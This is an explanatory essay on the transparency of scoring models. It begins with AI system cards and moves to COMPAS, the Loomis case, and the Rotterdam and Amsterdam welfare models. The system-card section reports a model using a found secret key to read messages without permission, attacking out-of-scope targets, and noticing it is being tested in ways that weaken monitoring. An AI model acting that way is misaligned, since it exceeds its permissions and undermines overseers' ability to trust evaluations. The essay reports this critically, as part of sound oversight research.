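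In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attempt at the forbidden route in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 real tasks from its own employees' coding work, with another model simulating the results of their actions. A monitoring model flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission.

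Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's warnings that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the same card, also gave Astra difficult hacking challenges, but in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result of zero would have misjudged how the model behaves when going out of bounds might help it with a hard task.

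Even the institute's result is hard to interpret, because Astra's reasoning often addressed whether the environment was simulated, and this may have changed its behaviour. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that had three days to test the model, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

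OpenAI also reports that Astra's chain of thought has become less useful for monitoring the model. When the company instructed models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text. The company still concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought, and is investigating methods that monitor internal activity.

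### What Anthropic's cards add

Anthropic already includes such methods in its system cards. One card has a section on "White-box analyses of model internals", which covers large-scale monitoring of a model's internal activity during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's work with Claude Mythos Preview, lists some of the features the researchers looked for, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

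These analyses can address questions that behaviour leaves open. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability work indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A tester who saw only a deleted file could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or knowingly broken a rule, and these problems need different fixes. OpenAI also notes that honest mistakes and strategic misbehaviour can look alike to a monitor that sees only actions.

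But "aware" is the researchers' interpretation of patterns of internal activity they saw during the actions, much as their names for the features in Haiku's addition graphs were interpretations. The work on small networks showed that several explanations can pass the same tests, so a reader would want to know which other explanations Anthropic had ruled out.

In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed that model's card and wrote that it lacked the kind of alignment work readers would expect for an Anthropic model. The card still contained enough for him to conclude that the model had a lying problem and was too willing to override users' restrictions. A card based on behaviour alone can therefore reveal serious faults, though it explains less about their causes.

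### Claims that readers cannot check

A developer can disclose more without others being able to verify what it discloses. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because the results depended on private testing systems, very large computing budgets or settings that customers could not use. The other companies' cards had similar weaknesses. Anthropic disclosed more than they did about how its models compared with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data, although it had stopped disclosing some details about the leaks.

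The Simula researchers also objected to how the card presented bad news. The card reports tests by the UK institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but Anthropic put this result under a reassuring headline. The researchers also found a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notice to the user. An outsider who tested the model on those tasks could mistake the safeguard's effect for a limit on the model's ability.

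Claims about a model's internals are harder still to verify. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and internal activity. Researchers often justify this work by citing the dangers of the most powerful models, yet companies usually keep those models' weights private. Outsiders can run their own prompts on a model that is open to customers and compare the results with the developer's behavioural tests, but without that access they cannot repeat an analysis like the one behind the claim that Mythos 5 knew it was breaking the rules.

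A regulator or court that receives a system card therefore has to ask not only what the developer found but also how far to trust a clean result. Developers can help answer that question without handing over their weights. They can plant behaviours in copies of a model, have auditors who do not know what was planted search for them by the usual procedure, and publish the share found along with the false alarms. Anthropic's test with the three saboteurs comes close to this, although it covered only five models and sabotage that was not hidden. The figures would be more convincing if an outside body chose the behaviours, since a developer could pick ones its auditors were likely to find.

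## The COMPAS risk score and the withheld formula

Outsiders can query many of the models that system cards describe, but Eric Loomis could not query COMPAS, the program that rated him a high risk of committing more crimes. Its developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge could still consider the ratings when sentencing him.

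### What Loomis could check

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a report on his background, which came with a COMPAS assessment. Its three bars, each on a scale of 1 to 10, showed a high risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending.

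The background report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis could see his scores and the answers to 21 questions about his criminal history, including one that listed 12 arrests. He could not see how much each answer counted or how the program combined them.

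Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair legal procedure. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court had ruled against a death sentence based partly on a confidential report that the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. Loomis said a secret formula put him in the same position. He also objected that the scores described groups of offenders rather than him individually, and that they took his sex into account.

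The Wisconsin court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, could correct the answers, and could offer other evidence that the scores were wrong. The court also thought the scores helped judges reach an individual sentence, provided they were only one factor among several. The sentencing judge had said after the sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

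But a defendant who can check the answers still cannot see how the formula weighs them. Similarly, an applicant to the lender in the first section could confirm that the file showed a missed payment without learning that this lowered the score by 1.10. Loomis's scores also depended largely on criminal history, which the judge had weighed separately, so the same arrests may have counted against him twice, and nobody in the courtroom could tell how much difference that made.

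The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said it scored everyone the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court did not settle the question, and accepted the use of sex because it made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

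The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge that

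- the company has kept the formula secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether they rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet tested them on Wisconsin's population, and they need regular checking; and
- Northpointe designed them for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, and so cannot correct for the error.

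### What Northpointe has published

Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998. Its manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), compares the method to how insurers estimate a driver's accident risk. The program calculates a raw score and ranks it against the scores of a comparison group, which is divided into ten equal bands. Someone in band 8 has a higher raw score than at least 70 per cent of the group. The band is not a probability of reoffending, and it can change if the agency chooses a different group. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), which answers agencies' questions, lists eight comparison groups, four of men and four of women. These separate groups fit the state's account of how COMPAS uses sex, although sex could also affect the raw score.

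The same document describes how Northpointe developed the scores. For general reoffending, Northpointe studied people who were starting probation or awaiting sentence, and counted any arrest within two years as reoffending. For violent reoffending, it used survival modelling, a statistical method that accounts for how long people go before an event such as a new offence. More is public about the data behind one version of the pretrial score, which came from 2,831 people charged with serious crimes in one Michigan county, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019).

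The manual also gives a formula for the violence score, though without the weights. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, quote it in roughly this form, where each w may be a different number:

violence score = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × education and work + w × history of breaking conditions

The last three inputs combine the answers to up to 26 questions. The full questionnaire has 137 questions. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of them concern a person's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk assessment has only six inputs.

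Northpointe fitted statistical models to records, but it also used theories of crime to choose inputs, and it has not disclosed which of these weights came from the data and which from experts' judgement. Rudin and colleagues do not class COMPAS as machine learning. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), their reply to commentators, they report the company's claim that COMPAS is logistic regression, like the lender's model. COMPAS may therefore be only partly a learned rule, but defendants cannot see the weights either way.

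### Error rates that outsiders could measure

The news organisation ProPublica showed that outsiders could study the scores without the formula. It used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then matched people assessed before trial to public records of later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published seven weeks before the Loomis ruling, counts a general score of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

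| Group | Reoffended | Low score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | No | 990 | 805 |
| Black defendants | Yes | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | No | 1,139 | 349 |
| White defendants | Yes | 461 | 505 |

Of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, 805, or 45 per cent, had a higher score. For white defendants, the figure was 349 of 1,488, or 23 per cent. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who did reoffend, was more common for white defendants, at 48 per cent compared with 28 per cent for black defendants.

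Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. The counts largely support this. Among people with a higher score, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a response to ProPublica by other researchers, also concluded that the reporters had failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased.

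ProPublica and Northpointe were dividing the same numbers by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 by all black defendants who did not reoffend, and Northpointe's measure divides the 1,369 by all black defendants with a higher score. The two measures are connected:

share of non-reoffenders with a higher score = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Here p is the share of the group that reoffended, v is the share of people with a higher score who reoffended, and t is the share of reoffenders who had a higher score. In this data, p was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If v had been 60 per cent and t 65 per cent for both groups, 46 per cent of black non-reoffenders and 28 per cent of white ones would still have had a higher score. When p differs between groups, no imperfect score can equalise v, t and the share of non-reoffenders with a higher score.

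Which measure matters more depends on whose position one takes. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, while a defendant who would not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score. The counts record only arrests, so they cannot show how much of the difference in p comes from offending and how much from policing.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mishandled the assessment dates and so overstated the share of defendants who reoffended, as 45.1 per cent instead of 36.2. Correcting the error lowers the 63 and 59 per cent figures but has little effect on the 45 and 23 per cent figures.

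ProPublica's data are also relevant to the dispute about sex. Among people rated high risk, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. This could happen if the program ranked women only against other women. Whatever the cause, a judge who took a woman's high score to mean the same as a man's would overestimate her risk.

Cofone and Strandburg want developers to disclose this kind of error rate first. Outsiders calculated the rates for COMPAS without the developer's help, but they needed a state with open records and many past cases, whereas Loomis had only his own scores.

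### Working backwards from the scores

ProPublica also estimated that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher COMPAS score than white defendants of the same sex and similar age, criminal record and later conduct. Rudin and colleagues object that this estimate depends on ProPublica's use of three broad age groups, because the score can change a good deal within a group. Since race and age were correlated in the data, some of the effect of age could have looked like an effect of race.

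To isolate the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues looked for the lowest raw score at each age. These scores often belonged to people with no criminal history before their current arrest, so they should have differed almost entirely because of age. If the formula in the manual was correct, the lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.

The violence score fell more slowly as age increased, by 0.205 a year up to about age 22, by 0.070 a year up to about 35, by 0.040 a year up to about 48, and by 0.026 a year after that. Three more years would lower an 18-year-old's raw score by about 0.62 and a 60-year-old's by about 0.08. Northpointe replied that the manual gave an informal description for practitioners and left out how the program transforms the inputs. Rudin and colleagues answered, "It is an equation!" Northpointe's reply makes it more likely that the pattern they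 found is a real feature of the formula, but it also means that anyone who trusted the manual would have misunderstood the effect of age.

After subtracting the effect of age, the researchers trained several models to predict the rest of each score from past charges, but the models predicted it poorly. Adding race barely improved the predictions. The researchers concluded that COMPAS seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history, and at most weakly on race once age and criminal history were known.

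Both conclusions are tentative. The researchers had none of the answers about education, work or drug use, and their method assumed that each input adds separately to the score. Northpointe also told them that the program counts arrests, not charges, and the link to criminal history became somewhat clearer when they repeated part of the analysis with arrests. Their work gives good reason to doubt ProPublica's claim about race, but only Northpointe could confirm what the formula does.

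Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible violence score. An outsider cannot tell whether someone typed a wrong answer, the program failed, or the formula really gives that result. Data-entry mistakes are probably common. If staff got 1 per cent of answers wrong, about 23 per cent of people would have at least one mistake among the 26 answers used to calculate the violence score.

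*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, one of the commentaries on their article, describes the case of Mr Rodríguez, who was refused parole because of an error. A prisoner who finds a wrong answer can prove that it is wrong, but needs the weights to show how much it changed the score. This weakens the Wisconsin court's view that it was enough for Loomis to be able to check the answers.

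### Secret scores for teachers in Houston

In 2017 a federal court in Texas was more receptive to a similar complaint in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The district used low scores on a measure of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results as grounds for dismissing teachers. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its methods secret. Teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and the district did not check them. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would require rerunning the whole analysis, which would change other teachers' scores.

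The judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were right. The two sides then settled, so the court never made a final ruling that the district had violated the constitution. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers could not verify. The judge did not order SAS to publish its methods, reasoning that a public body should stop using secret scores for such decisions if they cannot meet the requirements of due process, while the company could keep its methods secret.

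Houston used the scores to justify dismissing teachers, while the Wisconsin court accepted that Loomis would have received the same sentence without his. The courts also applied different standards. The Texas judge asked whether a teacher could verify the score itself, but the Wisconsin court was satisfied that Loomis could verify the answers used to calculate his. Loomis would have had a much stronger case under the Texas standard.

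### Whether the formula needs to be secret

Northpointe spent years developing COMPAS, and competitors could copy the formula if it were published. Rudin and colleagues accept that companies need some protection for such work, but argue that courts do not need COMPAS, because simple public rules predict new arrests about as well. One rule predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. When other researchers reported that a very short scale matched COMPAS, equivant questioned their testing but also cited the result as further evidence that COMPAS predicts well. This reply is a fair answer to the charge that COMPAS is inaccurate, but it gives courts no reason to prefer a secret formula to a public one.

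Companies can also protect an invention with a patent, which requires them to publish it. Rudin and colleagues report that by 2020 Northpointe was trying to get one.

Publishing the weights might help a few defendants lie more effectively, which is another argument for secrecy, but most of that risk exists already. Defendants cannot change their age or past arrests. They could lie about things like work, but someone asked how hard it is to find a well-paid job can already guess which answer looks better. Northpointe also includes questions to catch dishonest or careless answers, and these questions flag the most suspicious 5 to 10 per cent of people.

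Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its inputs and scoring. If so, the secrecy mainly affects defendants and judges. The law professor Brandon Garrett points out that the judge in a case like Loomis's understands the score no better than the defence does. Rudin and colleagues add that a judge who does not know how much age or criminal history contributed to the score cannot sensibly adjust it for something it leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme.

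A court could instead let the defendant's expert examine the formula under a confidentiality order, and the EU's highest court has since allowed for something similar with credit scores. This would address most of the commercial objection. With the weights and the answers, an expert could recalculate a score and show how much a mistake had changed it. But each defendant would have to pay for an expert or persuade the court to pay for one, and the public still could not debate the formula.

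### US courts and evidence rules since 2016

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the federal government filed a brief at the Court's invitation, and the Court declined to take the case in 2017. The Wisconsin ruling therefore stands, but it does not bind courts in other states.

State courts have disagreed about whether the defence may inspect other secret software in confidence. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that defence experts be given access, under a protective order, to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction that relied on the same program, although the defendant had not received the code. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Katyal argues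 that courts too often deny defendants this access. A 2019 Idaho law bars developers of pretrial risk scores from relying on trade secrecy to withhold information from a defendant.

In August 2025 the federal courts' rules committee published a draft Rule 707 for comment. Under the draft, machine output offered as evidence without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The draft does not require anyone to disclose a formula. It would also have been little help to someone in Loomis's position, because rules of evidence generally do not apply at sentencing. The Wisconsin court gave that reason for not considering whether COMPAS would meet the trial standard for scientific evidence.

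Much therefore depends on whether the agencies that use COMPAS test it themselves. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a jail in New Mexico, argues that agencies need to keep retesting such scores as institutions and the people in them change. The study credits the jail's last validation, in 2020, to Jackson and Mendoza. The two people who answered Rudin and colleagues on Northpointe's behalf have the same surnames.

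## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, read by outsiders

Like Eric Loomis, welfare recipients in Rotterdam could not see the model that scored them. In 2022, the city agreed to give the model to Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom that worked with the magazine WIRED. The newsroom had sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam gave it this much access.

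### How the city ranked 30,000 people

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, and every year the city investigates some of them to see whether it is paying them too much. From 2017 to 2021 it used a trained model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to choose many of them. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. According to Lighthouse Reports, officials only checked documents in some investigations, but in others they visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or loss of the benefit.

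The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, district, Dutch language skills, the length of a person's last relationship, dozens of records of appointments with the city, and caseworkers' opinions, some about physical appearance. It was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. During training, each new tree corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Each of the 500 trees checked up to nine conditions, such as whether the recipient was a woman, and produced a number. The program added up the 500 numbers and converted the total into a score.

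Officials called the project "welfare fraud analytics", but its model predicted unlawful payments rather than fraud specifically. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report by the city's project team, defines a past case as unlawful if investigators had reclaimed money or had changed or ended the benefit. The team left out intent because the records could not always prove it, so a person who had misunderstood a form counted the same as one who had hidden income.

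An early version learned that recipients whose home was listed as Breda or Suriname were often paid unlawfully. The team could see that this rule was useless. Nobody living outside Rotterdam can get welfare from the city, so investigators had almost certainly entered those addresses after discovering where the people lived. The team then wrote a program to reconstruct what the city had known about each person just before the investigation began.

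### The audit office's warnings

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised the model in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). It found that nobody could trace how the developers had settled ethical questions, and that a recipient called in for investigation could not clearly see what part the algorithm had played. It also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city's executive accepted all six of the office's recommendations.

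Rotterdam said it had looked critically at whether the model's inputs were discriminatory. The Dutch government reported this in its answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, and added that, according to the audit, the city needed to improve its records of these checks.

The city suspended the model in 2021. A WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center links the suspension to the auditors' findings, while the city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could not remove. Some later accounts credit the journalists with the suspension, but their investigation came out in 2023.

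### What the journalists obtained

Rotterdam first released the code used to train the model, a list of the inputs and their importance, and its own evaluations. It released the model file after months of further negotiation. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts showing how the values of each input were distributed. When the journalists opened the charts' source code, they found the real data, with one row for each person but no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. They kept it for their analysis, on the grounds that the investigation was in the public interest, and decided to delete it after publication.

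The journalists learned from the code that Rotterdam had written a test for whether the model flagged too many people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had not used the test. With the model file, the journalists could score anyone, including people they had made up. The training data gave them realistic profiles to start from and showed whom the model had learned from. According to PS News (2023), the data covered 12,707 past investigations. Only 52 of the people investigated, or 0.4 per cent, were under 27, compared with about 7 per cent of the city's welfare recipients. Yet age was by far the most important input, and the model gave younger people higher scores.

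Lighthouse Reports had the model but not the results of those past investigations, so it could show exactly how the model treated different people but not how often it was wrong about each group. ProPublica had been in the opposite position with COMPAS, since it knew who had been arrested again but did not have the formula.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The journalists counted a person as flagged if the score was in the top tenth for the training data, the same cut-off as in the city's unused test. They first compared groups as they appeared in the data, to see whether

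P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

A difference between women's and men's scores might have nothing to do with gender, because the women in the data might also be younger or have more children. So the journalists made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a woman and everyone in the other to a man, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores was then due only to gender. They did the same for the other inputs, but changed some of them together because they depended on each other. For example, a person listed as a parent must have at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies.

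In the original data, women scored 0.01 higher than men on average. When only gender changed, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so other differences between the men and women had been hiding part of the effect. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the women as the men. For parents, changing only that trait shrank the gap. Their share of the flagged group was about 1.7 times their share of the whole data, but changing everyone's record to show one child raised the share flagged to only 1.09 times the expected level. Most of the difference came from things that often go with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

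Language mattered more. About 20 inputs concerned it, and when the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone could have identified such biases before the model was used by examining its categories and the history of Dutch welfare. The list of inputs was reason enough to test the model, but it could not show how large an effect was, or that the model flagged relatively few Turkish speakers.

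The journalists also built whole profiles, based partly on interviews with people the city had investigated. When they gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26 per cent of them, over five times as many as when everyone had the profile of a single Dutch man. This produced some unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child, and the model's scores for them may mean little. The main results were mostly similar on an artificial dataset.

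Rotterdam accepted the findings on bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending the model. It now regarded the language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some people born in the Netherlands also read poorly. The city was designing a replacement and wanted it to be easy to explain, but would not share the details.

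### What the trees could tell a recipient

None of this would have told a particular woman why the city had chosen her. Suppose one of the 500 trees, with invented numbers, works like this:

| Passed the Dutch requirement? | Next question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Under 35? | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Yes | More than five appointments last year? | +0.03 | −0.02 |

If a 30-year-old with seven appointments passes the requirement, her number falls from 0.04 to 0.03. If a 50-year-old with two appointments passes, hers falls from 0.01 to −0.02, a drop three times as large. Passing the requirement therefore has no single weight, unlike a missed payment in the lender's model. The real trees could use up to 4,500 questions between them, and the effect of one answer depends on many of the others.

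A recipient with a copy of the model could still run it and look for a change that would have taken her off the list. She would first have to know that the model had picked her, because the city also chose people at random and through investigations of particular themes. She would then need all 315 of her inputs as the city had recorded them, the right version of the model, which the city retrained every year, and the cut-off, which depended on everyone else's scores.

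City officials knew little more about how people were ranked. They received a list with each person's rank, identification number and score, so an investigator could see that a woman was 200th but not why. The project team had warned that the scores were hard to interpret and should not be used for further analysis or communication.

The Dutch had recently seen the harm that false suspicions of this kind can do. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. A machine learning model had helped select parents for investigation, though the extent of its role remains unclear. Officials who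 get only a family's name and a score from such a model cannot tell the family what it has to disprove.

### Whether the model found unlawful payments

Investigators had found violations in about half of the training cases, but in only about 21 per cent of cases the city chose at random. The rates differed because most investigations had begun with a tip or some other sign of trouble. Some had targeted whole groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

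Suppose 20 per cent of recipients in both the north and the south of a city are overpaid. In the north, officials investigate 100 people whom neighbours have reported and find 60 overpayments. In the south, they investigate 100 people at random and find 20. A model trained on these cases learns that living in the north triples the risk, although the true rates are equal. Tests on more cases collected in the same way would appear to confirm the false pattern, as with the asthma rule. If officials use the model, they will investigate more people in the north, and the overpayments they find there will go into the next round of training.

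In 2017, Rotterdam tried random selection alongside the model's scores. Investigators examined 151 people from among the 1,000 recipients with the highest scores and 101 drawn at random from all recipients, without knowing who belonged to which group.

| Result | High scores | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit ended or money reclaimed | 40.4% | 30.7% |
| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Money reclaimed | 23.8% | 24.8% |

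The project team concluded that the model worked. The difference in the first row could easily be chance (p = 0.13), but the difference in benefits ended is unlikely to be (p < 0.01). This is fair evidence that the early model could pick out people whose benefits investigators would end, but weaker evidence that those people broke the rules more often. Everyone in the high-scoring group already appeared in the city's fraud records, if only because of a single report, compared with 31 per cent of the random group. The most important inputs mostly reflected how much contact a person had had with the city. The project team asked whether people with more contact were more likely to commit fraud or only more likely to be caught, and warned that the model could keep sending investigators back to the same people.

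High scorers were also more likely to have left welfare for work or study by the time the city drew up its final lists (8 per cent compared with 3 per cent). The model may have been flagging people who were about to stop needing welfare.

The journalists studied a later version, used in 2020 and 2021. According to the city's documents, it was 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If random selection finds a violation 21 per cent of the time, the model would find one about 32 per cent of the time, so roughly two-thirds of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy chart for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is probably too harsh for the highest risk scores, the only ones the city used, but a gain this small is a poor justification for searching people's homes.

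### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for selecting which new welfare applications to investigate. It was an explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model, with only 15 inputs. These included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. Officials flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

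The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could still have learned the investigators' biases. Reading the 15 inputs would not reveal this, because none recorded nationality. The city therefore tested the model on recent applications, had staff review the ones it flagged, and compared its errors across groups. Lighthouse Reports obtained the totals and calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

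| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants with no problem who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had no problem | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against people without Dutch nationality, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the measures cannot all be equal across the two groups when the groups differ in how often there is a real problem. The figures imply that there was a real problem with about 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others, as judged by the city's staff. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

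Its developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those of applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those of Western applicants. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. Non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, and after retraining that gap nearly disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

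The city's Participation Council, which included welfare recipients, never accepted the model. It persuaded the developers to remove age and other inputs, but in March 2022 it called for the project to end. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the errors for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing.

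### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

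The excess investigations probably happened because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of applicants. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting had balanced the errors for one set of applicants, but the next set may have been different. With so few applications, some of the change could also have been chance.

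The city's own account is more favourable. It reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement about performance, because privacy law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual applications, leaving it to work from the city's totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the government's Algorithm Register is even more favourable. It lists the model as out of use but still repeats the city's claims from before the pilot that the model selects applications better than staff and treats groups more equally.

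Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

Caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate. Amsterdam had tested them too, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that the old process was biased too. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

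## Earnest Operations, a lender accused of not testing its models

The Massachusetts attorney general accused the student lender Earnest Operations of never testing its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change how it lends (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

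No court has decided whether the accusations are true. Earnest settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office through an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a type of agreement the office can accept instead of suing. In it, Earnest denies every allegation and any breach of state or federal law, and cites avoiding the uncertainty of litigation as a reason for settling.

### The attorney general's account

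The following account of Earnest's conduct comes from the office. The company began lending in 2014, and its models generally assessed applications in three stages. Fixed "knockout rules" rejected some applicants early. A score then helped decide whether the others got a loan and at what interest rate.

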